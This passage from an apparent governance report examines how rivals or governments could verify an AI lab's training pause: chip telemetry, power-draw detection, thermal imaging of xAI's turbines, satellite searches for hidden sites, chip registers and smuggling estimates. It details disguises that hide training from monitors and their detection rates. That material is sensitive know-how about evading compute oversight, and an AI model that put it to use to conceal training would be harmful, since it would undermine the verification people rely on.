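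Even with perfect readings, the classifier detects only whether a chip is training. It counts permitted fine-tuning as training and cannot distinguish it from a frontier run. Anthropic's delay covers only pre-training, so the classifier would constantly flag chips doing post-training, even when working correctly. A telemetry check is much better suited to verifying a promise that a particular site does no training at all than to verifying the promises the labs have made.

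Reinforcement learning creates the opposite problem, because much of its computing goes into generating the model's attempts, which is inference. A lab can do this on separate chips from the ones that update the weights. Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement learning among their workloads, so their detection rates don't cover it. If 80% of a 10^27 FLOP reinforcement learning run went into generating attempts, only 2 × 10^26 FLOP would look like training. OpenAI's August pause was in reinforcement learning, so this method would have been least reliable for checking the work the company said it had stopped.

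### Measurements that do not depend on the lab's word

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the verifier can trust neither the chip nor its host computer. The verifier sends the chip problems to solve and times the answers instead of asking for readings. Some problems keep the chip's arithmetic units busy, and one type consists of steps that the chip has to do in order. A slow answer suggests that the chip is also doing something else. On an older NVIDIA chip, the T4, running a language model alongside the problems delayed the answers, and a larger model delayed them more.

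In another test, the verifier fills part of the chip's memory with random data and later sends queries that the chip can answer quickly only if it still holds the data. This makes it difficult to use that memory for other work without being noticed.

Monfared and colleagues describe the results as heuristic indicators, which fall short of proof. The results show how busy a chip is, so they could help confirm that a chip the lab calls idle is idle. They can't show whether a busy chip is training a model or serving users, and a lab that has paused training will still have many busy chips. Most of the tests also take computing power and electricity away from the lab's own work.

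The verifier can instead bring its own instruments. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200 and recorded it ten million times a second. Using five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. It detected at least 99% of training under three of four disguises it had not been trained on. Under the fourth, it detected 48–88%, depending on the model, and at least 98% after they added a rule to detect the dip during weight updates.

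The disguises cut training speed by 28–69%. A lab that used one for the example run would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips to finish on time, or about 1,200 to 2,900 racks instead of 880. A secret project of that size would be easier to find by other means.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no examples of cheating. The verifier records the chip's supply current while it does its declared work, then raises an alarm whenever the current departs from those recordings. On one H200, the method caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, although an estimate based on a single alarm could be far off.

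The method depends on recordings that cover all permitted work and contain no hidden training. If the verifier forgets to record one kind of permitted work, the monitor usually raises the alarm whenever the chip does that work, so the mistake is easy to notice. But if a lab secretly trains while the verifier is recording, the monitor can learn to accept training. In one test, detection of a type of hidden training fell to zero when training made up about 5% of the recordings that set the alarm threshold. The monitor still caught undisguised training, so a simple trial would not have revealed the fault.

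Someone must install and guard an external sensor on every chip, or on a sample the lab cannot predict. Fast measurements can also reveal the lab's secrets, since researchers have used similar signals to recover the structure and even the weights of neural networks. A lab would have good reason to refuse a rival this access, but it might accept a neutral operator who shared only the verdict with the rival.

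### Power at the level of a whole site

A single meter on a site's power supply would be far less intrusive. Choukse and colleagues recorded the power draw of a large training job and found that most of the fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Power swings in the largest jobs can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for AI racks, reports that a single H100's power draw drops by about 80% within milliseconds.

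*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes how a verifier might find this rhythm. It assumes that power drops by about 30% in each communication phase, or about 30 megawatts for the 106-megawatt version of the example run. The rhythm's frequency drifts as chips slow down or warm up, so a test for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it. The paper's method instead divides the power record into short overlapping segments, measures the strength of each frequency in every segment, and finds the slowly changing sequence of frequencies that stands out most from the background.

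In simulations, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, and with one every two seconds it was no better than chance.

A 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window gives an honest site about a 94% chance of at least one false alarm a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore added up the evidence from successive windows and set a much stricter threshold for the total. With this test, three of 2,000 simulated days at an honest site produced an alarm. The most effective disguise they tried hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, but the combined test still caught 87% of the runs that used it within a day. In nearly all of the runs it missed, the evidence did not build up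 on average, so more time would not have helped.

In a small experiment, that disguise also meant the model needed 93% more computing to reach the same quality. At that rate, the example run would need about 1,700 racks instead of 880. But the experiment used a model with only 30 million parameters, and the power data for the detection tests came entirely from a simulation. The inference part of that simulation was made for the paper and has not been tested against real measurements. On a real site, large batches of offline inference can draw power in a rhythm similar to that of training, and permitted fine-tuning certainly does.

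### Smoothing the curve for the grid

Labs have a good reason to remove these swings that is unrelated to secrecy. Regular fluctuations that match the natural frequencies of power lines and generators can damage them. Choukse and colleagues cite a January 2019 incident in which an unstable generating unit in Florida, with a driving force of about 200 megawatts, set off oscillations that stopped only after the unit went out of service. Utilities can limit how fast a site changes its power consumption and how much that consumption fluctuates.

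Choukse and colleagues compared three remedies:

- Software can give the chips extra work whenever their power drops. This slowed training by less than 5% in their tests, but it wastes energy and took up a considerable number of ordinary processors.
- The chip itself can hold its power above a set minimum, a feature that NVIDIA built into its GB200. In a simulation with the minimum at 90% of rated power, energy use rose by 10.5%.
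- Batteries or similar storage in each rack can charge during the dips and discharge during the peaks. This wastes little energy but costs more to install.

Companies already smooth the power draw of training. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta site with 83,000 GB200 chips. Meta's software removed the visible training pulses at the scale of the whole region and reduced performance by less than 3%. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar program that the company has run on real training jobs.

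This weakens the argument that hiding a run from a site meter is expensive. However, Kimpson and colleagues' method caught every simulated run in which the operator partly filled in the dips, so a faint rhythm may survive even when a chart looks flat. Nobody seems to have tried the method on a site like Meta's. Kimpson and colleagues did not model storage large enough to flatten the load completely, but they accept that it would erase the signal. The verifier would then need a meter between the storage and the chips. If the storage is inside the racks, the verifier would have to get almost as close to the chips as Gargiulo and Kulp did.

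### What a published power curve would prove

Suppose a paused lab published the power consumption of all its known data centres. Utilities usually compare planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, which are too coarse to show a one-second training cycle. Data at that resolution would show only how much energy the sites used, and a busy inference service can use as much as a training run.

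The energy total does set a limit on hidden computing, but a loose one. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy per operation on NVIDIA A100 chips. Declared 16-bit work took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending largely on the numbers in the calculation, while the cheapest hidden work took about 0.51. A verifier has to allow for honest work at the top of the range, so a lab whose work is at the bottom has energy to spare:

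hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × (2.19 − 1.10) + spare overhead energy) / 0.51

Here the overhead is the energy, in picojoules, that the chips use for anything other than calculation. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, the meter readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chips' full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed one because some formats allow faster arithmetic than others. One schedule, constructed to match an honest energy total, hid work equal to at least 0.41 times that capacity.

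If the verifier could also rerun the declared work under the same conditions and impose other strict checks, the limit fell to 0.059. If the same fraction applied to a very large site such as Colossus 2, it would still amount to about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP over three months, more than the whole example run.

A power curve is much more informative when it is low. The example run needs an average of at least 53 megawatts for three months, so a site that averaged 10 megawatts over that time, according to a meter the lab could not alter, cannot have hosted it. A lab that switched off its largest training cluster could give its rivals strong evidence about that site with very simple equipment, but it would have to leave hundreds of racks idle. OpenAI and Anthropic have not offered to do this. If a lab paused training but moved its chips to inference and research, its power curve would look much like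 that of a lab still training. The curve also would not cover a site the lab had left off its list, which a rival would have to find from outside.

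## Seeing a data centre from outside: xAI in Memphis

In 2025 a nonprofit law firm checked xAI's account of the power supply at its Colossus 1 data centre in South Memphis by flying over the site with a camera. xAI (now SpaceXAI) had begun building the data centre in the spring of 2024 and brought in gas turbines because the local grid could not supply enough electricity. The dispute was about air pollution, but the lawyers were in much the same position as a rival lab would be, because they had a claim about how much equipment was running and no right to enter the site to check it.

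### Counting hot turbines

The Southern Environmental Law Center began with ordinary aerial photographs. They showed 35 turbines, according to Data Center Dynamics' *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center*, while xAI had applied for permits for only 15. Memphis mayor Paul Young said xAI claimed to be operating just 15, according to HackSignal's *Environmental Group Exposes xAI's Hidden Pollution*. In April the law center commissioned a flight with a thermal camera, and the images showed 33 of the 35 turbines giving off heat, Gas Outlook reports.

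One legal defence of the turbines was that temporary sources of pollution can stay on a site for up to 364 days without a permit, an argument that Willison's technology weblog quotes from a webinar speaker. In May the Memphis Chamber of Commerce announced that xAI would remove some turbines, without giving a number. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) replied that the company seemed to be preparing to install many more at a second site. *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* reports that the county health department later granted a permit for 15 turbines at the first site, when images showed 24 there.

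The second site, Colossus 2, draws power from gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. xAI began installing them in August 2025, and Earthjustice's *60 day notice of intent to sue xAI Southaven Mississippi* lists at least 27, with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts. The news site Floodlight filmed them with a thermal drone for *'A different set of rules'*. By April 2026 the federal environmental regulator had taken no action, according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*. The civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI over the turbines in 2026. On 1 November, Stan (2026) reported in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that the suit was going ahead.

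The thermal images were strong evidence against xAI's reported claim because the claim was specific. If only 15 turbines were running, 33 should not have been hot. The same images would not have contradicted a vaguer claim, such as "We are using some of our turbines."

The images gave only a rough idea of how much power the site was using. A hot turbine is running, or was until recently, but it may be running at half its capacity, so multiplying the number of hot turbines by their rated capacity gives only their maximum output. The Southaven turbines average about 18 megawatts each, so the example run in the first section would need roughly four to eight of them, including cooling and other overheads. Analysts also have to add grid power, which rose from 8 to 150 megawatts at the first Memphis site, according to Data Center Dynamics.

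The images could not show what the chips were computing, because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat whether they are training a model or answering users' questions. As with a power curve, a low reading is more informative than a high one. If a lab said it had switched off its main training cluster, a thermal flight over the cooling equipment could show otherwise in an afternoon. Supporting the claim would take repeated flights, since each covers only a few minutes.

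### Estimating a site's capacity

Epoch AI, the source of the power estimates in the first section, finds data centres through news, company announcements, permits and satellite images. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: large cooling units on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

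The cooling units matter most for estimating power, because a site has to get rid of about as much heat as the electricity it uses. Analysts count the units and their fans, measure the fans, and compare them with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. They then calculate:

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

total site power = IT power × peak PUE

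IT power is the power that the computers and their networks use. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Given these figures, the model puts the cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matches the water flow stated in a permit. Few sites can be checked this well. For each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI chose 147.

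Permits often list backup generators and their capacity, but some of the largest sites have much less backup than they need to run at full power. Permits also rely partly on what the company reports. Anyone estimating xAI's Memphis power supply from its application would have counted 15 turbines.

Errors can exceed Epoch AI's usual factor of 1.4 when analysts misidentify equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Standard Amazon data centres are also difficult to assess because they have no obvious external fans, even though one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

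Outsiders can know a site's capacity without knowing who uses it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the site at 237 megawatts of IT power and lists Google DeepMind as its user, but marks the user as "speculative". Labs rent much of their computing from cloud companies, and the terms for a particular building are often secret. A lab could therefore do a secret run in a building that every public map shows under another company's name. If a paused lab published a full list of its rented sites, it would give up little except some commercial secrecy, and outsiders would have a specific claim to test.

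The other limit is that analysts have not listed every site. Epoch AI estimates that on 3 December 2026 its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. If a secret run were equally likely to be on any part of the world's capacity, and analysts could recognise it at every listed site, finding nothing would lower a rival's estimate of the chance of a secret run from 20% to only about 12%. In practice the estimate should fall by less, because analysts cannot recognise training from above and a cheating lab would prefer an unlisted site.

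### Looking for one large hidden site

Before the Memphis flights, Wasil, Reed and colleagues had listed ten ways to check compliance with an AI treaty, including remote sensing and energy monitoring (*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024). They thought infrared imaging was particularly promising for finding concealed data centres, because the heat is hard to mask. They expected energy monitoring to reveal large violations but perhaps not small ones, and warned that a violator could build underground, disguise a data centre as another heavy user of power, or divide the work among smaller sites. They gave no detection rates.

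*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that the smallest data centre satellites can reliably detect uses about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A building for that many chips needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor but has the cooling equipment of a much larger building. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger buildings. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hotel or hospital.

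Koopmanschap and Barten rely mainly on a test of an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size. The sample was small, and none of the sites was deliberately hidden. They accept that a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

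The example run needs about 160,000 H100-equivalents to finish in three months, so it is above that range. A slower run could use a smaller site. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that 10^27 FLOP over two years would take about 20,000 H100 chips and 32 megawatts, as much power as 26,000 homes use. But a two-year run makes sense only if a treaty has slowed the whole field. Parshall estimates that, at the present rate of progress, a run longer than about four and a half months is not worth starting, because a later run with better chips and methods would overtake it. Finishing in that time would take about 107,000 H100s and 170 megawatts, or roughly half as much power with the most efficient newer chips.

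A load of that size is unusual but not unique. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. Mines also run day and night. Someone looking only at electricity records would have to find out what each of these sites was to identify the hidden one.

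The lab could try to hide the chips in a factory that already uses a lot of power. Parshall assumes that the chips would attract attention if they drew more than a fifth of the factory's load. A 32-megawatt site would then need a factory that averages about 150 megawatts. The United States has around fifty of these, all in well-documented industries such as oil refining, steel and chemicals. The three-month run, at 106 megawatts before cooling, would need a factory that uses more than 500 megawatts.

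More unusual hiding places also have drawbacks. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could work under the sea, but large training runs need frequent hands-on repairs, and satellites would probably reveal the construction. Underground sites are easier to maintain. An ordinary-looking industrial building is easier to set up than either, because deliveries and staff attract no notice, but it may be easier to find once it is running.

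### Inside a declared site, or spread across many

None of this helps if the lab trains secretly at a data centre it has declared. The building, cooling units and substation are all supposed to be there, and a satellite image would look the same with or without the secret training. The verifier would have to rely on measurements taken inside.

A training run can be harder to detect from outside if it is divided among many small sites. In some newer training methods, each site trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally exchanges updates with the others. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each would hold 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart point out that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 US homes, and think this is too little for power records to reveal a secret data centre.

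Parshall reaches a more hopeful conclusion by considering much smaller sites and a verifier with much greater powers. A site with 16 H100s, the largest that one draft treaty would exempt from registration, draws about 26 kilowatts with cooling. That is about 20 times the average household's use, and it hardly varies between day and night. Fewer than 1% of commercial buildings that average more than 50 kilowatts have such a flat load, so a small site with its own meter would stand out. Inspectors would have to look for sites hidden behind a larger customer's meter by visiting possible hosts at random.

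If *k* hidden sites are spread among *N* possible hosts, the number of visits needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is approximately

visits ≈ N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k))

Parshall counts about 235,000 US sites that could hide 16 chips. A run of 10^27 FLOP over two years would need 1,313 of these sites, so inspectors would have to make about 536 visits, or 268 a year. The table gives Parshall's results for three sizes of site, assuming the lab can equip each site with as much memory as it needs.

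| Chips per site | Power per site | Sites needed | Inspections a year for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26 kW | 1,313 | 267 |
| 128 | about 200 kW | 174 | 181 |
| 2,048 | 3.3 MW | 12 | 77 |

A lab can hide smaller sites in more places, but it needs more of them, and inspectors have to find only one. If the lab can also hide small sites inside very large hosts, the number of inspections needed rises to about 800 a year. US workplace safety inspectors carry out about 30,000 a year. Training faster would not help the lab much, because a run eight times as fast needs eight times as many sites, which offsets the shorter time inspectors have to find one. Smaller runs are harder to catch, and detecting one of 10^25 FLOP would take about 40,000 inspections a year.

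If inspectors made enough visits for a 95% chance of detection and found nothing, a rival's suspicion would fall from 20% to about 1.2%. This assumes that they recognise every hidden site they visit. If they overlooked half, they would need about twice as many visits.

Parshall supports the idea with cases in which utilities found hidden loads. A power company in British Columbia compared readings along its network to locate cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, at perhaps 4,000 sites drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts each, and cut annual theft by more than 80%. The comparison is imperfect because theft creates a gap between the power a line delivers and the power customers' meters record, and a lab that paid its bills would create no such gap.

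*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from MIRI, the institute that drafted the treaty, also concludes that a run spread over many sites would be highly unlikely to stay secret. Both assessments assume a government that can obtain meter records or enter buildings. A rival lab can do neither, and a government could do so only on its own territory. Scher and Thiergart were considering how one state could catch another, so they have less confidence in finding buildings and prefer to track chips from the factories that make them.

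## Counting chips: what smuggling to China shows

Chip accounting tracks every AI chip from manufacture to destruction. A secret cluster would show up as missing chips, even if nobody found the building. Scher and Thiergart think this is practical because very few companies make AI chips. The United States has tried to keep advanced chips out of China since October 2022, and its record gives some idea of how well anyone can track chips when buyers have strong reasons to hide them.

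### How the books balance

A full system would have five steps.

1. Manufacturers report how many chips of each model they made and where they shipped them.
2. A register lists each chip's serial number, model, owner, location and user.
3. Inspectors visit the sites and compare the chips they find with the register. Scher and Thiergart suggest leaving security cameras behind, to show that declared chips stay where they are.
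4. Owners report every resale, move and destruction, with proof that scrapped chips no longer work.
5. The verifier reconciles the totals:

unexplained chips = opening stock + chips acquired − chips resold, returned or destroyed − chips counted

Inspectors do not have to count everything. If a share *s* of the registered chips is missing and they ask to see *n* serial numbers chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one gap is

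1 − (1 − s)^n

If OpenAI had moved the 160,000 H100-equivalents for the example run out of its fleet, 9% of the fleet would be missing, and inspectors who sampled 32 chips would have a 95% chance of noticing. If 1% were missing, they would have to sample about 300 chips for the same chance. The lab must not know in advance which chips will be sampled, and inspectors have to check all the sites quickly enough that nobody can show them the same chip twice.

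Sampling the register cannot reveal a chip that was never on it. To find such a chip, the verifier needs the manufacturer's shipping records. Outsiders have no access to these, so they estimate production from company accounts and analysts' reports. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high end of most estimates is about twice the low end, a range far too wide to reveal the loss of 160,000 H100-equivalents.

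### What one lab would have to disclose

A list of the chips a lab owns would be nearly useless for checking OpenAI or Anthropic, because they rent almost all the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* names Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. The declaration would have to cover every rental contract in every country, and the cloud companies would have to confirm that they supply the lab with no other chips.

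Some computing is hard to assign to anyone. Microsoft has run OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI neither controlled nor paid for. According to Epoch AI, counting or excluding such arrangements can change a developer's total by 10 to 25%. For OpenAI, even 10% is about 174,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the example run uses. AI companies also own some clusters jointly with outside investors or data centre developers. SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, now rents computing to Anthropic and Google. Without common rules, two labs might both list the same data centre, or both leave it out.

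A lab inside a larger company has to account for its parent's chips as well as its own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. That was around 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million. The rest ran advertising, search and cloud services, and 5% of it would have been enough for the example run.

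The list must also include chips that are not yet running. A chip can spend weeks or months between delivery and first use, and manufacturers often record a sale when the chip reaches a server assembler. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025 and about 16 million were running. Most of the difference is probably due to ordinary delay, but those 4 million H100-equivalents are 25 times what the example run needs.

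Disclosing the register would not slow the lab's work, but it would show competitors how much the lab could train next year and how much it depends on each supplier. A lab would probably prefer to give the register to an auditor who reported only whether it balanced.

### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of the AI computing power in China and four times what the example run needs.

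Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. Working from the export side, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. After adjusting for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected smuggling, it got a median of 530,000. Working from the Chinese market, it multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sold and added an allowance for buyers who did not use dealers, which gave 700,000. The figure of 660,000 comes from blending the two distributions.

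Other estimates are lower but compatible. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips entered China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk extended this estimate to the end of 2025 and got 452,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI's model of the Chinese market also borrows from the CNAS model.

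In the largest prosecution, the US Justice Department indicted several employees of the server maker Supermicro, accusing them of diverting $2.5 billion of NVIDIA chips to a company that was sending them on to China. Epoch AI converts this to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, nearly enough for the example run. Prosecutors specifically allege that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025. These are allegations, but a plea deal in the much smaller Hao Global case supports the conclusion that 1,776 H100s reached China.

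### How the diversions came to light

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, comes closest to the reconciliation described above. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips since 2023, while NVIDIA counted the equivalent of about 86,000 across the company's sites. The gap of about 50,000 chips, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents, was enough to show where investigators should look, but it does not prove smuggling. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of these chips was diverted.

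Customs records can be compared between countries in the same way. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found further diversions in public documents and trade data. C4ADS covered only six months of government records and warned that its count almost certainly understates the total.

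Nobody knows what fraction of smuggling these methods catch. Epoch AI assumes about 25%, with a range of 10 to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 25% were also the chance of noticing that a lab had diverted chips, a rival who thought there was a 20% chance of diversion would lower that estimate only to about 16% after seeing no report of it. Discovery is also slow. Catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments, but that is less useful to a rival who wants to know what a lab is doing during a six-week delay.

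Chip counting could work better or worse on AI labs than export controls have worked on smugglers. Nobody kept a register of where the chips went after their sale, and a good register would surely have tracked them better. But smugglers have to get chips across a border, while a lab that wants extra capacity can rent it legally. US rules generally let Chinese customers use chips through foreign cloud companies, and Epoch AI's smuggling figures leave those chips out.

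### Finding a chip by the delay of its reply

A register would be easier to keep up to date if chips could confirm their own positions. In the usual proposal, a server at a known place sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and the server times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ (signal speed × round-trip time) / 2

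Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, or about 200 kilometres in optical fibre. If a server receives a valid answer 10 milliseconds after sending its query, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. The chip is probably no more than 1,000 kilometres away, since almost all traffic uses fibre. Congestion and slow processing can make a chip seem further away than it is, but a genuine reply can't make it seem closer. Timing replies to several servers in different places narrows the area further.

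The method can therefore show that a chip is in Texas rather than China. It is much worse at identifying which building the chip is in, because an uncertainty of a tenth of a millisecond in the chip's processing time corresponds to 10 to 15 kilometres. A rival lab mostly cares about the building. If a lab moved its chips from a declared site to an undeclared one in the same city, the replies would look much the same.

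Scher and Thiergart say the key is the main weak point. Anyone who extracted it from the chip could respond from another location, so the chip has to resist tampering by its owner. They expect the method to need newly made chips, or a second processor attached to existing ones. A chip that doesn't respond might be broken, in storage or hidden, and someone would have to check in person.

NVIDIA has released Fleet Intelligence, software that customers can install to monitor their own chips. The company has not said publicly that it can verify chips' locations to the standard US lawmakers want. But Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that the reaction from NVIDIA's staff in private was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request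 to confirm this.

### The Chip Security Act

Foster cosponsored the Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling to China. A House committee passed a version in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

The bill had not become law by early December. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), it was one of three chip-security bills that negotiators were considering for the annual defence bill, whose final text is due that month. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to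 China.

Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department could require chips to report their locations, but it could also settle for on-site audits or statements from companies. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits when it should require random ones, since a company that knows the date can move chips beforehand. The department would have up to a year to impose the first requirements.

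For a rival of an American lab, the bill's scope is a bigger problem. Its main requirement applies to chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, where this requirement would not apply.

### How many missing chips are too many

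The latest published total for the world's stock of AI chips, 20 million H100-equivalents, is nearly a year old. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of sales by the main chip designers, shows about 4.5 million H100-equivalents shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued through 2026, manufacturers have since added roughly 30 million, and the stock is now about 50 million. This estimate could easily be wrong by a third.

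The example run needs 0.32% of this stock. The table shows how long the run would take on the missing chips if different shares of the stock were missing, assuming one organisation controlled them all and could use them together.

| Share of world stock missing | H100-equivalents | Time for the example run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50,000 | About 10 months |
| 0.32% | 160,000 | 3 months |
| 1% | 500,000 | 1 month |
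| 3.3% | 1,650,000 | 9 days |

The last row uses the share of chips that had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025, which was 660,000 H100-equivalents out of 20 million. The true share could have been from 1.5 to 8%. Dealers sold much of this compute to many buyers in lots of dozens or hundreds of chips, so few of those buyers could have attempted a frontier training run.

The 0.1% in the top row comes from *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that also estimated Anthropic's delay. *AI 2040* suggests that the world might keep the unmonitored share of computing that low. The figure is the optimistic end of an 80% confidence interval, so the group presumably sees about a one-in-ten chance of a share that low or lower. Smuggling alone has put about 33 times that share beyond the reach of US controls.

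Even 0.1% might not be low enough. Ten months is well over Parshall's limit for a worthwhile training run, but that limit would not hold if the rest of the industry had paused. The same 50,000 H100-equivalents could also complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month.

Larger errors are acceptable in a single lab's chip records because its fleet is much smaller. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for December 2025. The last column shows the width of each 90% confidence interval divided by the 160,000 H100-equivalents the run needs.

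| Lab | H100-equivalents used (90% interval) | Share the run needs | Width of interval, in runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 (1,251,000–2,185,000) | 9% | 5.8 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 (1,008,000–2,549,000) | 10% | 9.6 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 (842,000–1,717,000) | 13% | 5.5 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 (606,000–1,638,000) | 16% | 6.5 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 (551,000–700,000) | 26% | 0.9 |

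Public estimates are therefore too imprecise to reveal a missing cluster at any of the first four labs. SpaceXAI has the narrowest range, and it was also the only independent developer that owned most of its chips, which were in a few very large, visible sites. An audited register would be far more precise. If it accounted for OpenAI's chips to within 1%, the unexplained chips would need more than two years to finish the run.

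### Older chips, custom chips and what a balanced register proves

Older chips are the hardest to add to a register. They changed hands before anyone was recording serial numbers for this purpose, many lack the security that location checks need, and some are now scrap. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals because sales have grown so fast that the effect is small. The omission matters much more to a verifier. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so about 6.7 million H100-equivalents date from before that year. They make up only 13% of today's estimated stock but could support some 40 runs of the example's size.

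When NVIDIA sells a chip to Microsoft, both companies record the sale. But Google designs its own chips and uses many of them itself, so a verifier would need records from its suppliers. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, the most important supplier, shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. An 8% error in that quarter's figure alone would hide the example run. Epoch AI is least sure of its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips, which Anthropic uses, because it has little direct evidence of how many exist.

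Chip accounting measures capacity, so even perfect records would not show what the chips are doing. They could give a rival good evidence that a lab has no large cluster beyond its declared ones, which neither satellites nor power meters can provide. They would also establish how much computing the lab has to explain. For OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, that is about 3.8 billion H100-hours every three months, of which the example run would use 350 million.

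## Cloud providers and chips that report what was run

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips, so the companies they rent from already have records of how much computing they use. A rival could ask those companies whether a lab's account fits the records. But several of them also sell AI models and may have their own reasons to expose or protect a lab.

### What Anthropic rents, and from whom

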